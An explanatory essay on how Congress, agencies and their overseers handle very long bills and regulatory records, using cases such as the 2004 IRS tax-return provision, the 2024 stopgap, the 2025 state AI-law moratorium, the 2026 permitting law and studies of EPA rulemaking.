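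Committees come closest to passing both tests on ordinary bills. Their members have held hearings, their staff know the existing law, and both parties have seats. But people often join a committee because they care about its subject, so they may want more spending on it than the rest of the chamber does. A member from a city who relies on the agriculture committee for advice about farm subsidies will probably be hearing from people who favor the subsidies.

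On an omnibus bill, the committee's leaders are also the proposers. When the last four bills appeared in January 2026, the budget newsletter issue *January 20, 2026* (fedbudgetguy, 2026) linked to summaries by the Republican and Democratic committee staffs in each chamber. Members could therefore compare up to four accounts of the same bill on the day of its release. For the Homeland Security bill, the House Democrats issued a statement instead of a summary, which was a sign that something was in dispute.

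Rival summaries work well when the parties disagree, because each side has a reason to publicise what the other would rather leave out. They work less well for a provision that both sides accepted as part of a trade. Neither side gains by drawing attention to it, and it may be too minor or too embarrassing to appear in any of the four summaries. A member who consults several colleagues has the same problem if they all read the same summary, because their opinions may all come from the people who wrote the bill.

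Dividing the text among independent readers would avoid this. The 2020 bill would have taken one person 78 hours to read, so 12 people could have read it in six and a half hours, at about 466 pages each. One member's office would struggle to spare 12 people, but a group of members could supply them together. The members would have needed to recruit the readers before the text existed and give each one a subject they already knew. Even then, a reader assigned to taxes could miss a clause in the health pages that changed what the tax pages meant.

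### Waiting periods and their waivers

The House already requires a bill's text to be public for 72 hours before the bill comes to the floor, to give members time to read it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives* (2021) explains. If a bill has not gone through a committee, the text members vote on must be identical to the text leaders posted, according to another edition of the report. Otherwise, leaders could post a draft, wait 72 hours and then replace it with a different text.

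Until a few years ago, the requirement was three calendar days, excluding most weekends and holidays (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Counting in hours closed a loophole, because the day a text appeared had counted as a full day even if it was posted shortly before midnight. But the change also opened a smaller loophole, since leaders can now post a bill on Friday evening and hold the vote on Monday evening, with most of the reading time falling on a weekend.

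The larger weakness is that the House can waive the rule at any time, and the members who decide whether to do so are usually the ones who want the bill to pass. The House can pass the bill under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, or it can adopt a special rule, by simple majority, that sets the waiting period aside. Either way, it can take up, debate and pass a bill in one day, even if nobody had seen the text that morning.

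In January 2026 the House voted well before 72 hours were up. Waiting until Friday morning would have allowed the full 72 hours, but leaders wanted to finish before members left for their recess. ArcaMax's report describes them struggling to hold their narrow majority together on the special rule that Thursday morning. A handful of majority members could have insisted on more time by refusing to support the rule, but that would have meant defying their leaders and perhaps bringing a shutdown closer.

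A second safeguard, which delays the special rules themselves, has the same weakness. A special rule normally has to wait one legislative day before the House considers it, unless two-thirds of those voting agree to consider it sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2019) lists this and other exceptions. But a majority can pass one resolution that removes the two-thirds requirement for a later one. Republicans did so for a budget bill in June 2026, by 213 votes to 211 (House Rules Committee Democrats, *H. Res. 1336*, 2026). Democrats did the same when they held the majority, for example in July 2022 (House Rules Committee, *Waiving a Requirement of Clause 6(a) of Rule XIII*, 2022).

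Even when the House follows its 72-hour rule, one person doesn't have time to read a bill as long as the one in 2020. The wait is more useful to people who each need only a few pages. A hospital association can search for its own payment rates, a reporter can look for a familiar name, and an agency lawyer can check whether a new clause contradicts an old one. They can then warn members of Congress about problems the members wouldn't have found alone. But people searching this way will miss things that nobody expected.

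### Reading requirements and limits on length

Reformers have also tried to make legislators read bills before voting on them. During the health care debate of 2009, the conservative group Let Freedom Ring asked members of Congress to pledge not to vote for a health reform bill unless they had personally read all of it. The legal scholar Hanah Volokh later proposed a general rule that legislators who had not read a bill's full text should vote no or not vote. Volokh argued that members have a duty to understand the law they are making, and that knowing the policy behind it isn't enough. Jones's article was written to rebut this proposal.

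Under her rule, members would vote no by default on bills they hadn't read. If enough members followed it, leaders who wanted a bill to pass would have to make it short enough to read or release it earlier. But the first members to follow the rule would be voting against bills that still passed, and if many did so on the last night before a deadline, they would shut down the government over a text that most of them might have supported. A pledge has the further problem that members who already planned to vote no give up nothing by signing it, and if only they sign, the result doesn't change.

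It is also hard to check whether a member has read a bill. Jones found a draft law for state legislatures that would make each member swear that they had read and understood the bill, and would have one person read the whole text aloud before any vote. In March 2021 a US senator insisted that clerks read out a 628-page pandemic relief bill. The reading took nearly 11 hours, and the chamber was almost empty for most of that time. At that speed the December 2020 bill would take about four days and nights. Reading a bill aloud doesn't oblige anyone to listen, though it delays the vote, which may give others time to study the text.

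Volokh also suggested giving members a marked-up version showing how a bill changes the existing text, which would probably help more than her main rule. Jones opposes that rule but accepts that many of the accompanying proposals have merit. A marked-up version adds pages, but it makes the bill easier to understand because readers no longer have to find the old statute and make the changes by hand.

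Drafters could get around a limit on length by using denser type, referring to other laws instead of spelling things out, or leaving details for agencies to decide later. They could also split one bill into ten and hold all the votes on the same night. Splitting would still let members reject one part and keep the others, as House members were able to do with Homeland Security in January 2026. But it would make some bargains impossible, because two groups that each dislike the other's half of a deal may trust each other only if both halves pass in one vote.

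Many states limit bills by subject instead. Ohio's constitution limits each bill to one subject, but the state's courts have usually enforced this only when the violation was blatant. In December 2026 an Ohio budget bill still grew from eight pages to 120, as Tobias and Zuckerman reported in *How an eight-page Ohio budget bill became a 120-page grab bag* (2026). At the density of a federal draft, 120 pages would take less than two hours to read, so legislators had a much better chance of reading their bill than Congress did in 2020.

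Halbert (2026), in *HB 645*, also criticised what appears to be the same bill, on behalf of the research group Policy Matters Ohio. She objected that legislators had added provisions on childcare payments, Medicaid and a cap on state spending at the end of the session, too late for the usual scrutiny and public comment. Governor Mike DeWine had already vetoed similar changes to the spending cap in the last budget, and Halbert urged him to veto them again, along with the rest of the bill.

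## Provisions missed or caught in long US bills

At least one senator's office has divided a huge bill among staff who knew the subjects it covered. At 6 a.m. on Saturday 20 November 2004, members of Congress received an omnibus bill that combined nine spending bills. It ran to more than 3,646 pages with its explanatory text, and leaders wanted it passed that day. Kent Conrad, a Democratic senator from North Dakota, called in his staff and gave each person the parts closest to their field.

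Steve Bailey, Conrad's tax counsel, who had worked on tax for over 20 years, found section 222 in the part of the bill covering the Treasury. The paragraph of about 60 words let the chairmen of the two appropriations committees send agents into Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offices to see "any tax returns", regardless of other laws on disclosure. Conrad gave this account in the Congressional Record, available on govinfo.

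Staff of the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law, found the paragraph separately that morning. According to the committee's *Finance Committee Jurisdiction Over Tax Issues* (2004), they and the committee's two senior senators tried all day to have it removed, but made no progress until more senators joined them.

### How section 222 got in and out

Ted Stevens, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Robert Byrd, its senior Democrat, both said they hadn't known about the paragraph. Stevens said in the floor debate, also on govinfo, that Democratic staff had been with his own when they read the bill through, but neither group had stopped the paragraph.

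The IRS had written the text. In *Everson Explains IRS Role in Drafting Disclosure Provision in Omnibus Bill*, its commissioner, Everson (2004), told Conrad that House appropriations staff had asked for language letting them visit processing centres, as the tax committees' staff could. IRS staff had little time and wrote in the same access without the privacy protections that went with it. They assumed that House lawyers would correct the draft or someone else would vet it.

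The House did hear about section 222 before voting, but what it heard was wrong. *What you won't learn about the “Istook amendment”*, from the liberal watchdog group Media Matters, noted that House appropriations chairman Bill Young had discussed the section on the floor but had wrongly agreed with a colleague that it didn't reach individual tax returns. A New York Times editorial that Conrad put in the Congressional Record argued that anyone who read the paragraph could see the problem, yet the people who drafted it hadn't.

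Stevens objected when Conrad asked the Senate to delete the section. The House had already passed the same text, and Stevens warned that people would lose legal rights the next day if the bill failed. He promised never to use the power. Conrad replied that Stevens would soon be replaced as chairman and that his successor had made no such promise.

The Senate then passed the bill along with two measures to cancel the section. One was a single line in the U.S. Senate's *H. Con. Res. 528* (2004) directing clerks to strike it from the copy prepared for the president. Congress held the bill back until the House agreed, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Honest Mistakes’ or ‘Beyond the Pale’?* reported, and extended stopgap funding to 8 December. The House agreed by 381 votes to 0 on 6 December, according to the legislative tracker Legilist. The extra funding let Congress fix the bill without closing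 any offices, and it also helped that nobody wanted to defend the section.

### Two provisions found after one chamber had voted

In 2025, House Republicans put much of President Trump's domestic programme into one budget reconciliation bill of more than 1,000 pages. The Senate can pass this type of bill by simple majority. One section barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. A House committee published that section on 11 May, and 40 state attorneys general signed a letter against it on 16 May. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

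On 3 June, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she hadn't known about the section, on pages 278 and 279, and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill if every other vote had stayed the same, although leaders might have found another vote or removed the section to keep hers.

The Senate still had to vote, and its rules for reconciliation bills let members offer a long series of amendments. Senators first rewrote the limit as a condition on federal broadband money. State officials and child-safety groups kept opposing it, and a compromise on a shorter limit collapsed. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the limit. But in December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

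The November 2025 bill that ended a 43-day government shutdown was several hundred pages long. Senate leaders had added a section allowing senators to sue the government for at least $500,000 each time investigators obtained their phone records without the notice the section required. It applied retroactively to January 2022, so it covered several Republican senators whose records prosecutors had obtained while investigating the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Senators had about a day to read the text before they passed the bill on 10 November. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee responsible, complained that leaders had added the section at the last moment without consulting the subcommittee.

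House members noticed the section before they voted two days later. Republicans on the House Rules Committee criticised it, and Speaker Mike Johnson said he was angry. But any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate and prolonged the shutdown. The House passed the bill by 222 votes to 209, and Johnson promised a separate vote on repealing the section. Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, voted no because of the section.

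In November, House members had found the clause in time, understood it and disliked it, but most Republicans still voted for the bill. More time to read it would not have helped, because they had no acceptable way to refuse. In May, a House member who objected to the AI section could have demanded its removal without closing any agencies, but Greene did not know the section was there.

### Outside readers and the December 2024 stopgap

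On the evening of 17 December 2024, Johnson released a 1,547-page stopgap spending bill, three days before funding ran out. Its main purpose was to keep agencies open until March, but it also included about $100 billion in disaster aid, rules for the middlemen who negotiate drug prices, limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and much else. One person would need about 21 hours to read it at the rate used earlier for omnibus bills.

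By the next morning, thousands of people were picking through it online. Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, posted against it more than a hundred times that day. Some of the complaints were accurate. The bill was very long for a stopgap, most of its pages had little to do with keeping agencies open, and it did allow members of Congress a pay rise. Other claims that Musk wrote or passed on were false:

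- Members' pay would go up by 40%. The bill lifted a freeze on their pay, which would have allowed a rise of at most 3.8%.
- It provided $3 billion for a football stadium in Washington. In fact it transferred control of the old stadium site to the city and provided no money to build a new one.
- It paid for "bioweapon labs". The provision concerned laboratories that study dangerous infections under containment.

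The pay claim was hard to check because the bill gave no percentage. A reader had to know that a separate law sets a formula for members' pay, then use it to work out the maximum. The false stadium claim was easier to correct, but someone still had to find the right pages and explain them to people who had already made up their minds.

Trump, then president-elect, came out against the bill on Wednesday afternoon, and it had been abandoned by the evening. The outside readers, who had no vote on the bill, had in effect blocked it with Trump's help. On Thursday the House rejected a 116-page replacement, which leaders had released only hours before the vote. A 118-page version passed on Friday and became law on Saturday.

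Some of the measures dropped from the bill had broad support. The stadium transfer passed the Senate on its own that same weekend, but the drug-pricing rules did not pass until February 2026, more than 13 months later. The false claims don't fully explain that delay, since many Republicans objected to the bill's cost and extra measures, and Trump also wanted it to address the federal debt limit. But members had perhaps a day to study the bill, and during that time they were flooded with calls about things it didn't do.

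### Experts and the 2026 permitting law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) rewrites the rules for federal approval of pipelines, power lines, mines and other projects. Two Democratic senators, Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, wrote it with two Republicans. The official text, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), is dated 30 September, almost six weeks before a key procedural vote on 9 November. The Senate held no hearing on the bill, and no committee wrote a report explaining it.

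In *This is not the permit reform deal that was advertised*, Symons (2026) warned on 8 October that the bill would restrict future presidents. By the end of that month, lawyers had spent weeks searching the text for loopholes. News coverage in early December still presented the bill's fine print as a late discovery. Raw Story's *Fine print in bill headed to Trump’s desk* (2026), which summarised a New York Times report, appeared the day after the House vote.

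Most of their worries concerned "project certainty". Section 1401 stops federal agencies from revoking or changing permits except in limited circumstances. Its supporters wanted to prevent presidents from blocking types of energy they dislike, as Trump had done with wind farms. Heatmap's *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) describes an apparent drafting error that would have exempted any project with all its permits from regulations written later. Nat Keohane, whose climate policy group backed the bill, told the reporter Emily Pontecorvo that some legitimate legal readings of it were not what its drafters intended. He had good reason to play down such problems, so his view is better evidence than an opponent's.

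The bill's authors responded with a 494-page amended version, which outsiders had about two days to study. One person could read that many pages in about seven hours, but analyzing the changes also meant comparing the two versions, looking up the laws they amended and predicting how judges would apply the result. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposed the bill, said a full analysis wasn't possible in the time and covered only its main concerns.

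The group found improvements in section 1402, which lets developers sue over unfair treatment. A developer would now have to show that the government acted in bad faith, and could collect money only through a court order or a court-approved settlement. But the group thought that adding the word "immediate" made another provision worse. Agencies could now alter a permit to protect human health or the environment only if the harm was immediate, which could exclude a project that slowly raised cancer rates.

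Another new exception covered any action taken under "any applicable law or regulation". A broad reading would let agencies do almost anything that section 1401 seemed to forbid. Earthjustice expected courts to reject that reading but couldn't predict what reading they would adopt instead. Even a legislator who read the exception carefully couldn't have known what it would do, because its effect depended on how courts would later interpret it.

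The amended version also appeared to set a one-year deadline for a huge range of federal decisions, perhaps including broadcasting licences and security clearances for military sites. Earthjustice raised this possibility but said it hadn't had time to evaluate it. The fixes to the first draft had added new text, which reviewers had much less time to examine.

The Senate passed the bill even though more than a hundred law professors had asked it to reconsider, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *The High Cost of the ‘Affordability’ Bill* (2026), by Robert Verchick, one of the signatories. House Democrats who work on climate policy asked for more debate. The House passed the bill on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, according to NPR's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026). Trump signed it two days later, according to the White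 House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Agencies and courts will now take up the arguments over what section 1401 means.

Rejecting BAAJA would have left the old permitting laws in force without closing any government offices. Members who had heard the warnings could have voted no, or asked for a few more weeks, with much less disruption than in the 2025 shutdown. Many of them thought the bill's benefits outweighed its faults. Whitehouse (2026), in *On the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act*, defended it as a way to connect large amounts of clean power to the grid, but conceded that it would make it harder for groups to block projects. Supporters also feared losing their chance to pass the bill when a new Congress took office in January.

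The uncertainty may even have attracted votes. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told NPR that each side was betting that easier building would most benefit its own kind of project. Clearer wording might have shown one side that it was wrong.

### Can outside readers stand in for a legislator?

| Provision or bill | Pages | Time with the text | Who noticed | Outcome |
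|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tax returns, 2004 | Over 3,646, with explanatory text | Less than a day | Staff of two Senate committees | Removed before the president signed |
| Stopgap, December 2024 | 1,547 | About a day before it collapsed | Members, activists and Elon Musk | Leaders abandoned the bill |
| Limit on state AI laws, 2025 | Over 1,000 | About ten days before the House vote | State officials, campaign groups and some members | Removed by the Senate |
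| Senators' lawsuits, November 2025 | Several hundred | About a day in the Senate, three in the House | House members and reporters | Became law, then repealed |
| Permit protections in BAAJA, 2026 | 494 as amended | Nearly six weeks for the first text, two days for the amended one | Lawyers and environmental groups | Became law with changes |

Outsiders had almost no chance to help in 2004, when the text was only hours old. They were most useful on the AI limit, where they had weeks to respond and a specific provision to focus on, and the Senate could still vote on that section separately. In the BAAJA case, outsiders also had time and expertise, and they won several changes, but the drafters kept the parts they had bargained over.

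Outside readers have an advantage over any single office because there are so many of them. If a bill contains one harmful clause and 100 people search independently, each with only a 2% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one will spot it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if each person also has a 5% chance of reporting a harmful clause that isn't there, the legislator will receive, on average, two correct warnings and five false ones.

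If each warning comes with a page number and takes 20 minutes to check, checking seven would take under two and a half hours, which is still far quicker than reading 1,547 pages. This calculation no longer holds when the readers aren't independent. A hundred people repeating one post have roughly the same chance of finding the clause as the post's author alone, and the legislator's office still has to answer all their calls.

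Outsiders also tend to search only for what affects them. Software and AI tools can speed up these searches, but there may be no group looking for a clause that harms everyone slightly. Outsiders also don't have to weigh a bad clause against the rest of a bill. Musk, for example, could demand the end of the stopgap without having to answer to flood victims for the delay in their aid.

False alarms take up some of the limited time legislators have for review, and they make later warnings less believable. After a week of hearing about a 40% pay rise that didn't exist, an office might reasonably ignore the next caller who reports an outrageous provision on page 1,112. A proposer can also use one false claim to discredit accurate ones made alongside it. Requiring certainty before anyone speaks up would be worse, though. Earthjustice's warning about the one-year deadline may turn out to be wrong,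 but the group said how unsure it was and gave the section and page so others could check.

### Why repeal is weaker than refusal

Either chamber can stop a bill by refusing to pass it, but repealing a law takes both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The people who wanted the provision can therefore block its removal.

The House voted 426 to 0 on 19 November 2025 to repeal the section on senators' lawsuits, which the Senate had quietly added to a bill the House could hardly reject and which the House had passed a week earlier. The next day in the Senate, Lindsey Graham, whose own records prosecutors had obtained, blocked a request to pass the repeal without a vote. The repeal moved forward only when House leaders attached it to the January 2026 spending package, which senators also could not easily refuse. It became law on 3 February,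 after the section had been in force for about 12 weeks.

A repeal may also leave some of the damage in place. Under a general federal statute, liabilities that arose under a law survive its repeal unless the repealing act expressly says otherwise, so a careless repeal could stop new claims but leave existing ones in force. Physical effects are even harder to undo, since repealing section 1401 won't restore land where a company has already built a mine under a permit the section protects.

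The change of Congress in January 2027 will make little difference to BAAJA's immediate prospects. Republicans are losing their majority but keeping the White House, so Trump could veto any repeal, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In November, 41 senators could have blocked the bill, because it needed 60 votes to pass the Senate.

The 2004 correction was much easier because section 222 never became law. Conrad and Grassley's staff had found it in the short period when Congress could still change the copy going to the president. Even so, both chambers had to agree to the fix, and the House took 16 days to do so.

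### When "I did not know" is an excuse

A member of Congress who votes for a bill and later disowns one of its clauses can keep credit for the popular parts and avoid blame for the rest, because it is hard to prove that the member knew about the clause.

Greene's account is plausible, because admitting that she hadn't read the bill brought her much ridicule, and she kept opposing limits on state AI laws after the Senate removed this one. But the section had been public for ten days and 40 attorneys general had written a letter about it, so she or her staff could have found it with a quick search. She may instead have seen it and ignored it until her supporters objected. Another Republican, Mike Flood of Nebraska, said at a town hall that he had also missed a provision in the bill, one that would make it harder for judges to enforce their orders.

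Johnson may not have known in November 2025 what Senate leaders were adding to the bill, but he knew by the time he asked the House to pass it. His earlier surprise therefore can't explain that vote, although the wish to avoid a longer shutdown can.

The evidence is better for 2004. Roll Call's *When Congress Acts In the Dark of Night, Everyone Loses* (2004) concluded that apparently nobody had known about or intended the access to individual returns. Everson's letter supports that view with an account of who asked for the language and what they wanted, and the account is more credible because it embarrasses the IRS. But everyone involved had a reason to describe the outcome as an accident, and a House aide did deliberately ask for wider access to IRS offices. If committees had to record who requested and who reviewed each clause, it would be easier to check whether members' claims of ignorance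 were true.

Even when a member sincerely says "I did not know", voters learn little about how that member will behave next time. If voters accept ignorance as a full defence, members have less reason to read bills or to hire people who can. Leaders can also more easily persuade members to vote for something unpopular if those members can plausibly plead ignorance.

### Provisions that nobody finds

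All five cases are known because somebody noticed the provision, so they can't show how often a harmful clause passes unseen. They also probably overstate how easy such clauses are to recognise, because "any tax returns" makes a better headline than a changed date in a cross-reference.

People find some mistakes after a bill becomes law because the mistakes cost them money. Congress accidentally left a phrase out of the 2017 tax law, so restaurants and shops had to deduct the cost of renovations over 39 years instead of all at once. Businesses soon noticed, but Congress didn't fix the error until March 2020. They would have had much less reason to report an error that lowered their taxes.

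Congress could roughly estimate how many troubling provisions readers miss by having two teams search the same bill separately. Suppose one team lists 20 provisions, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's provisions. If it also found about half of all the troubling provisions in the bill, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so they have missed about five. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

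The estimate would probably be too low because it assumes that every provision is equally easy to find and that the teams don't tend to overlook the same ones. Both teams would probably miss a clause whose effect depends on an obscure statute, and a drafter who wanted to hide something would choose that kind of clause. In 2004, two groups of staff independently found section 222 within hours, which suggests that it was fairly easy for a tax specialist to spot. Their success is very weak evidence about the rest of the 3,646 pages.

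## Regulatory complexity as a burden on agencies and their overseers

Laws like BAAJA leave many details to agencies, which settle them by writing rules. An American agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and later publishes a final version with an explanation. The agency reviews the comments and can accept or refuse each change they request, but its own rules are also subject to review. The president's budget office checks the most important rules before publication, courts can strike a rule down, and Congress can cancel one by passing a law. Companies can therefore send an agency more than its staff can read, and the agency can do the same to its overseers.

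### Why companies send agencies so much

Law professor Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that American procedure encourages people to overwhelm agencies with paperwork. Appeal courts often limit the pages, margins and even font size of a brief, so lawyers have to choose their best points. Comments on a proposed rule have no such limits, so a company can send as much as it likes, and the agency has to spend the time reading it. Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure".

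Court decisions make it safer for companies to submit too much than too little. A company that wants to challenge a rule in court generally has to raise the same objection during the comment period, or it loses the right to do so. A vague objection usually doesn't count, so the company has to be specific and supply evidence. The agency has to respond to every significant comment, and a court may send the rule back if the agency missed one. A careful lawyer will therefore include every objection that might matter later, since adding one takes little work and leaving out the wrong one could lose the case.

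This makes it laborious for an agency to refuse a request. Suppose a company raises 200 objections, and each takes agency staff three hours to check and answer. That is 600 hours, or 15 weeks of one person's time. If the staff skip the 50 that look weakest and the company sues over all of them, with only a 1% chance of winning on each, it has about a 39% chance of winning on at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). For some of the 50, it may be quicker to give the company what it wants.

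Agencies protect themselves in court by explaining too much. The law requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Courts have rejected rules for leaving something out, but Wagner knew of no case in which a court had rejected one because the statement was too long or too technical. Some judges examine rules much more closely than others, and an agency can't tell in advance which judges it will get, so it prepares for the strictest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically writes more than 100 pages in response to comments, even on a minor rule.

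Wagner calls the result information capture. Older theories of regulatory capture describe officials who favour an industry because they hope for jobs or political support from it. Information capture can also happen to officials who are determined to resist, and it doesn't require bad faith. As the record grows, groups with little money drop out because they can't afford to follow it. The agency then loses the people who would have pointed out the industry's weak claims.

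Some companies overwhelm agencies on purpose. One corporate lawyer told the researcher Cary Coglianese that his side tried to build a persuasive record "to sort of overwhelm the agency". Coglianese also spoke to a trade association whose documents from a dispute with the EPA filled about a foot and a half of shelf space. When the association appealed, it had to fit its case into 100 pages to meet the court's limit. Its representative admitted that on many of the issues they dropped, "we were just whining". This is only one case, and the association had years to learn which points mattered. But it could sort its own arguments once it had to, and it could probably have done this with less work than the agency's staff would have needed.

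Wagner therefore wants to limit what participants can file. But a large industry can get around a limit by filing through several subsidiaries and trade associations, which a small environmental group cannot do. She also proposes that courts defer more to an agency when a wide range of groups took part throughout, and examine a rule more closely when a group with a real stake could not afford to take part.

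### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined 90 rules that the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution. Each rule covered a different industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Law students used the agency's index of documents for each rule to record who had contacted the EPA and when. They also read the EPA's account of the significant comments and noted whether each resulting change weakened or strengthened the rule.

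Most of the contact took place before the EPA published its proposals for public comment. The agency took about four years on average to prepare a proposal, and in that time it recorded an average of 170 contacts with industry per rule, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. After publication, industry supplied about 81% of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules, while industry commented on all of them.

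On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. About 83% of the changes weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes (correlation 0.56).

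The study is good evidence that participation was one-sided, but weaker evidence that the EPA was overloaded. Industry filed about 35 comments per rule, which may have been a manageable number to read, although some may have been very long. About half of industry's early contacts came from the EPA's own formal requests for information, because it needed facts that only factory owners had. Companies may have won many changes because they were right about how their equipment worked. A badly drafted proposal would also attract more complaints and deserve more changes, which could produce the same correlation.

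The data have other limits. The EPA generally didn't name the industry commenters behind a request, so the researchers assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. Students often disagreed about how to classify changes, especially the rare ones that strengthened a rule. The researchers also couldn't tell big changes from small ones, so a little extra flexibility and an exemption for a major industry might each count as one change.

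Another possibility is that the EPA expected this pressure and began with stricter proposals than it wanted, so the final rules might have ended up about where it intended. Wagner and colleagues doubt this because courts consider each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising with industry on the others. The agency also can't know in advance how many objections it will receive.

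Public interest groups did influence when the rules came out. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, and the researchers expect that these groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those deadlines. Such lawsuits are cheap to bring and nearly always succeed, because the group only has to show that the agency missed a date set by Congress. Large factories' toxic emissions had been practically unregulated before 1990, so almost any rule was an improvement. But the deadlines gave the EPA less time to check what companies told it, which may have made it more dependent on them.

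### How agencies write for the people who check them

Rachel Potter, a political scientist who used to work in the White House office that reviews rules, studied the agencies that propose them in her book *Bending the Rules* (2019). She argues that when agencies expect opposition from the president, Congress or the courts, they use procedure to make interference harder. The law professor Bernard Bell describes these procedural choices in a review of the book.

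When writing a rule, an agency decides how to present it, what to assume in its analysis, how clear to make the summary, and how much to put in the preamble, the explanation printed before the rule itself. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, it presented the rule as a measure to protect children, although most of the harm from smoking appears in adults. In a rule on drivers' hours, the Department of Transportation assumed that drivers would spend their compulsory breaks asleep.

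Agencies also decide whom to consult and for how long. They can hold public meetings or negotiate with the affected groups before drafting. If they can show good cause, they can issue an interim rule before taking comments. Comment periods usually last about 60 days, but some agencies routinely allow much more time than others, according to a Cato Institute review. Agencies can also open a comment period while Congress is in recess.

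Timing gives agencies a further advantage. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (Potter 2017) argues that agencies speed up rules when the political climate is favourable and delay them when it isn't. In *Bending the Rules Symposium Response*, Potter compares this to an employee who expects the boss to dislike a project and so hands it in late on a Friday afternoon, which breaks no rule but leaves the boss less time to review it.

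Potter's data cover about 11,000 rules proposed between 1995 and 2014. For about 2,900 of them, she measured the length of the preamble and used 28 standard formulas to score the readability of the summary. She then compared periods when each branch of government was likely to be friendly or hostile to the agency. She counted a president as hostile if his party usually opposed the agency's aims, and Congress as hostile if a united party with the same views controlled at least one chamber. For the courts, she used the number of cases they decided in the agency's field.

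When the courts were active, agencies wrote longer preambles and slightly less readable summaries. When the president or Congress was hostile, agencies wrote longer preambles mainly if interest groups were also likely to object, and their summaries were not clearly less readable. Potter, quoted in Notice & Comment's *Procedural Politicking and Auer Deference*, calls the effect of the courts "strong and consistent" and the effects of the other two branches weaker but still clear.

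The typical preamble in her data had about 6,300 words, and the average was more than 10,100 for agencies that faced frequent legal challenges. At 240 words a minute, these lengths take about 26 and 42 minutes to read. That is manageable for one rule, but 11,000 rules in 20 years is about 550 a year, and reading a typical preamble for each would take about 240 hours, or six working weeks. A congressional aide with other duties couldn't do that and would have to wait for an interest group to complain about a particular rule.

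Bell thinks the longer preambles may have an innocent explanation. An agency that expects a lawsuit needs to show judges its reasoning in detail, and it can't write one preamble for the court and a shorter one for Congress. Agencies that wanted to hide what they were doing could write a confusing summary more easily than thousands of extra words, yet summaries barely changed. A confusing summary also wouldn't deter judges, because they don't choose which rules to review and the challengers' lawyers explain to them what is wrong with a rule.

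Potter replies that an agency trying only to write the best possible rule would have no reason to write differently when the political climate changed. She counts writing for a sceptical court as strategic, even when it isn't sinister. She thinks the summaries matter less to judges than to interest groups, which have many rules to watch and may overlook one that sounds dull.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as strategic. For an overseer, it matters more whether the extra words make a rule easier or harder to judge, and word counts don't measure that. Bell notes that Potter has only anecdotal evidence that longer preambles aren't necessarily more informative. He suggests looking at periods when Congress was hostile but the courts were quiet. If preambles still grew longer, agencies were probably writing with Congress in mind. Potter accepts that her measures of opposition are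 imperfect and that strategic behaviour rarely leaves definitive proof. Bell finds her evidence on the other procedural choices more convincing.

### Too many laws in Italy

Legislators can also overload the officials who have to carry out their laws. A ministry can't protect itself by vetoing a law. The Italian study by Gratton, Guiso, Michelacci and Morelli explains why politicians might keep adding laws anyway, and why this can be hard to stop.

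In their theory, incompetent politicians pass laws to look competent, and voters can tell them from competent politicians only after officials have put a law into practice. Suppose this takes three years. A politician who expects an election in five years has reason to avoid a bad law, because its faults will be obvious by then. One who expects an election within two years can take credit for the law before anyone knows how it turned out.

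The extra laws then slow down the officials who have to apply them. If, for example, a reform now takes six years to carry out instead of three, even a full five-year term is too short for voters to judge it. Politicians can therefore go on passing bad laws after politics has become stable again. Gratton and colleagues call the efficient state Weberian, after the sociologist Max Weber, who described bureaucracy at its most orderly, and they name the clogged state after Franz Kafka. A short period of political instability can push a country from the Weberian state into the clogged one and leave it there.

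Italy went through such a period in the early 1990s, when corruption scandals destroyed the parties that had governed since the war. The parliaments elected in 1992 and 1994 each lasted about two years of a possible five. As their theory predicts, Gratton and colleagues found that the bureaucracy became less efficient as poor-quality laws multiplied. But Italy also changed its electoral system in 1993 and spent the decade preparing to join the euro. Both could have led to more or hastier laws, and comparing Italy before and after the crisis can't fully separate their effects from those of the crisis itself.

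### When the detail is useful

Many people who must follow rules want them to be detailed. The Cato Institute's review is mostly critical of long rules but accepts that some firms prefer a text that spells out exactly what they must do. A short rule that tells factories to take "reasonable" precautions is easy to read, but nobody knows what it requires until an inspector or a judge decides. Vague wording can also suit the agency. Notice & Comment quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's warning that agencies have an incentive to write vague rules and fill in the meaning later if courts accept their readings of their own rules.

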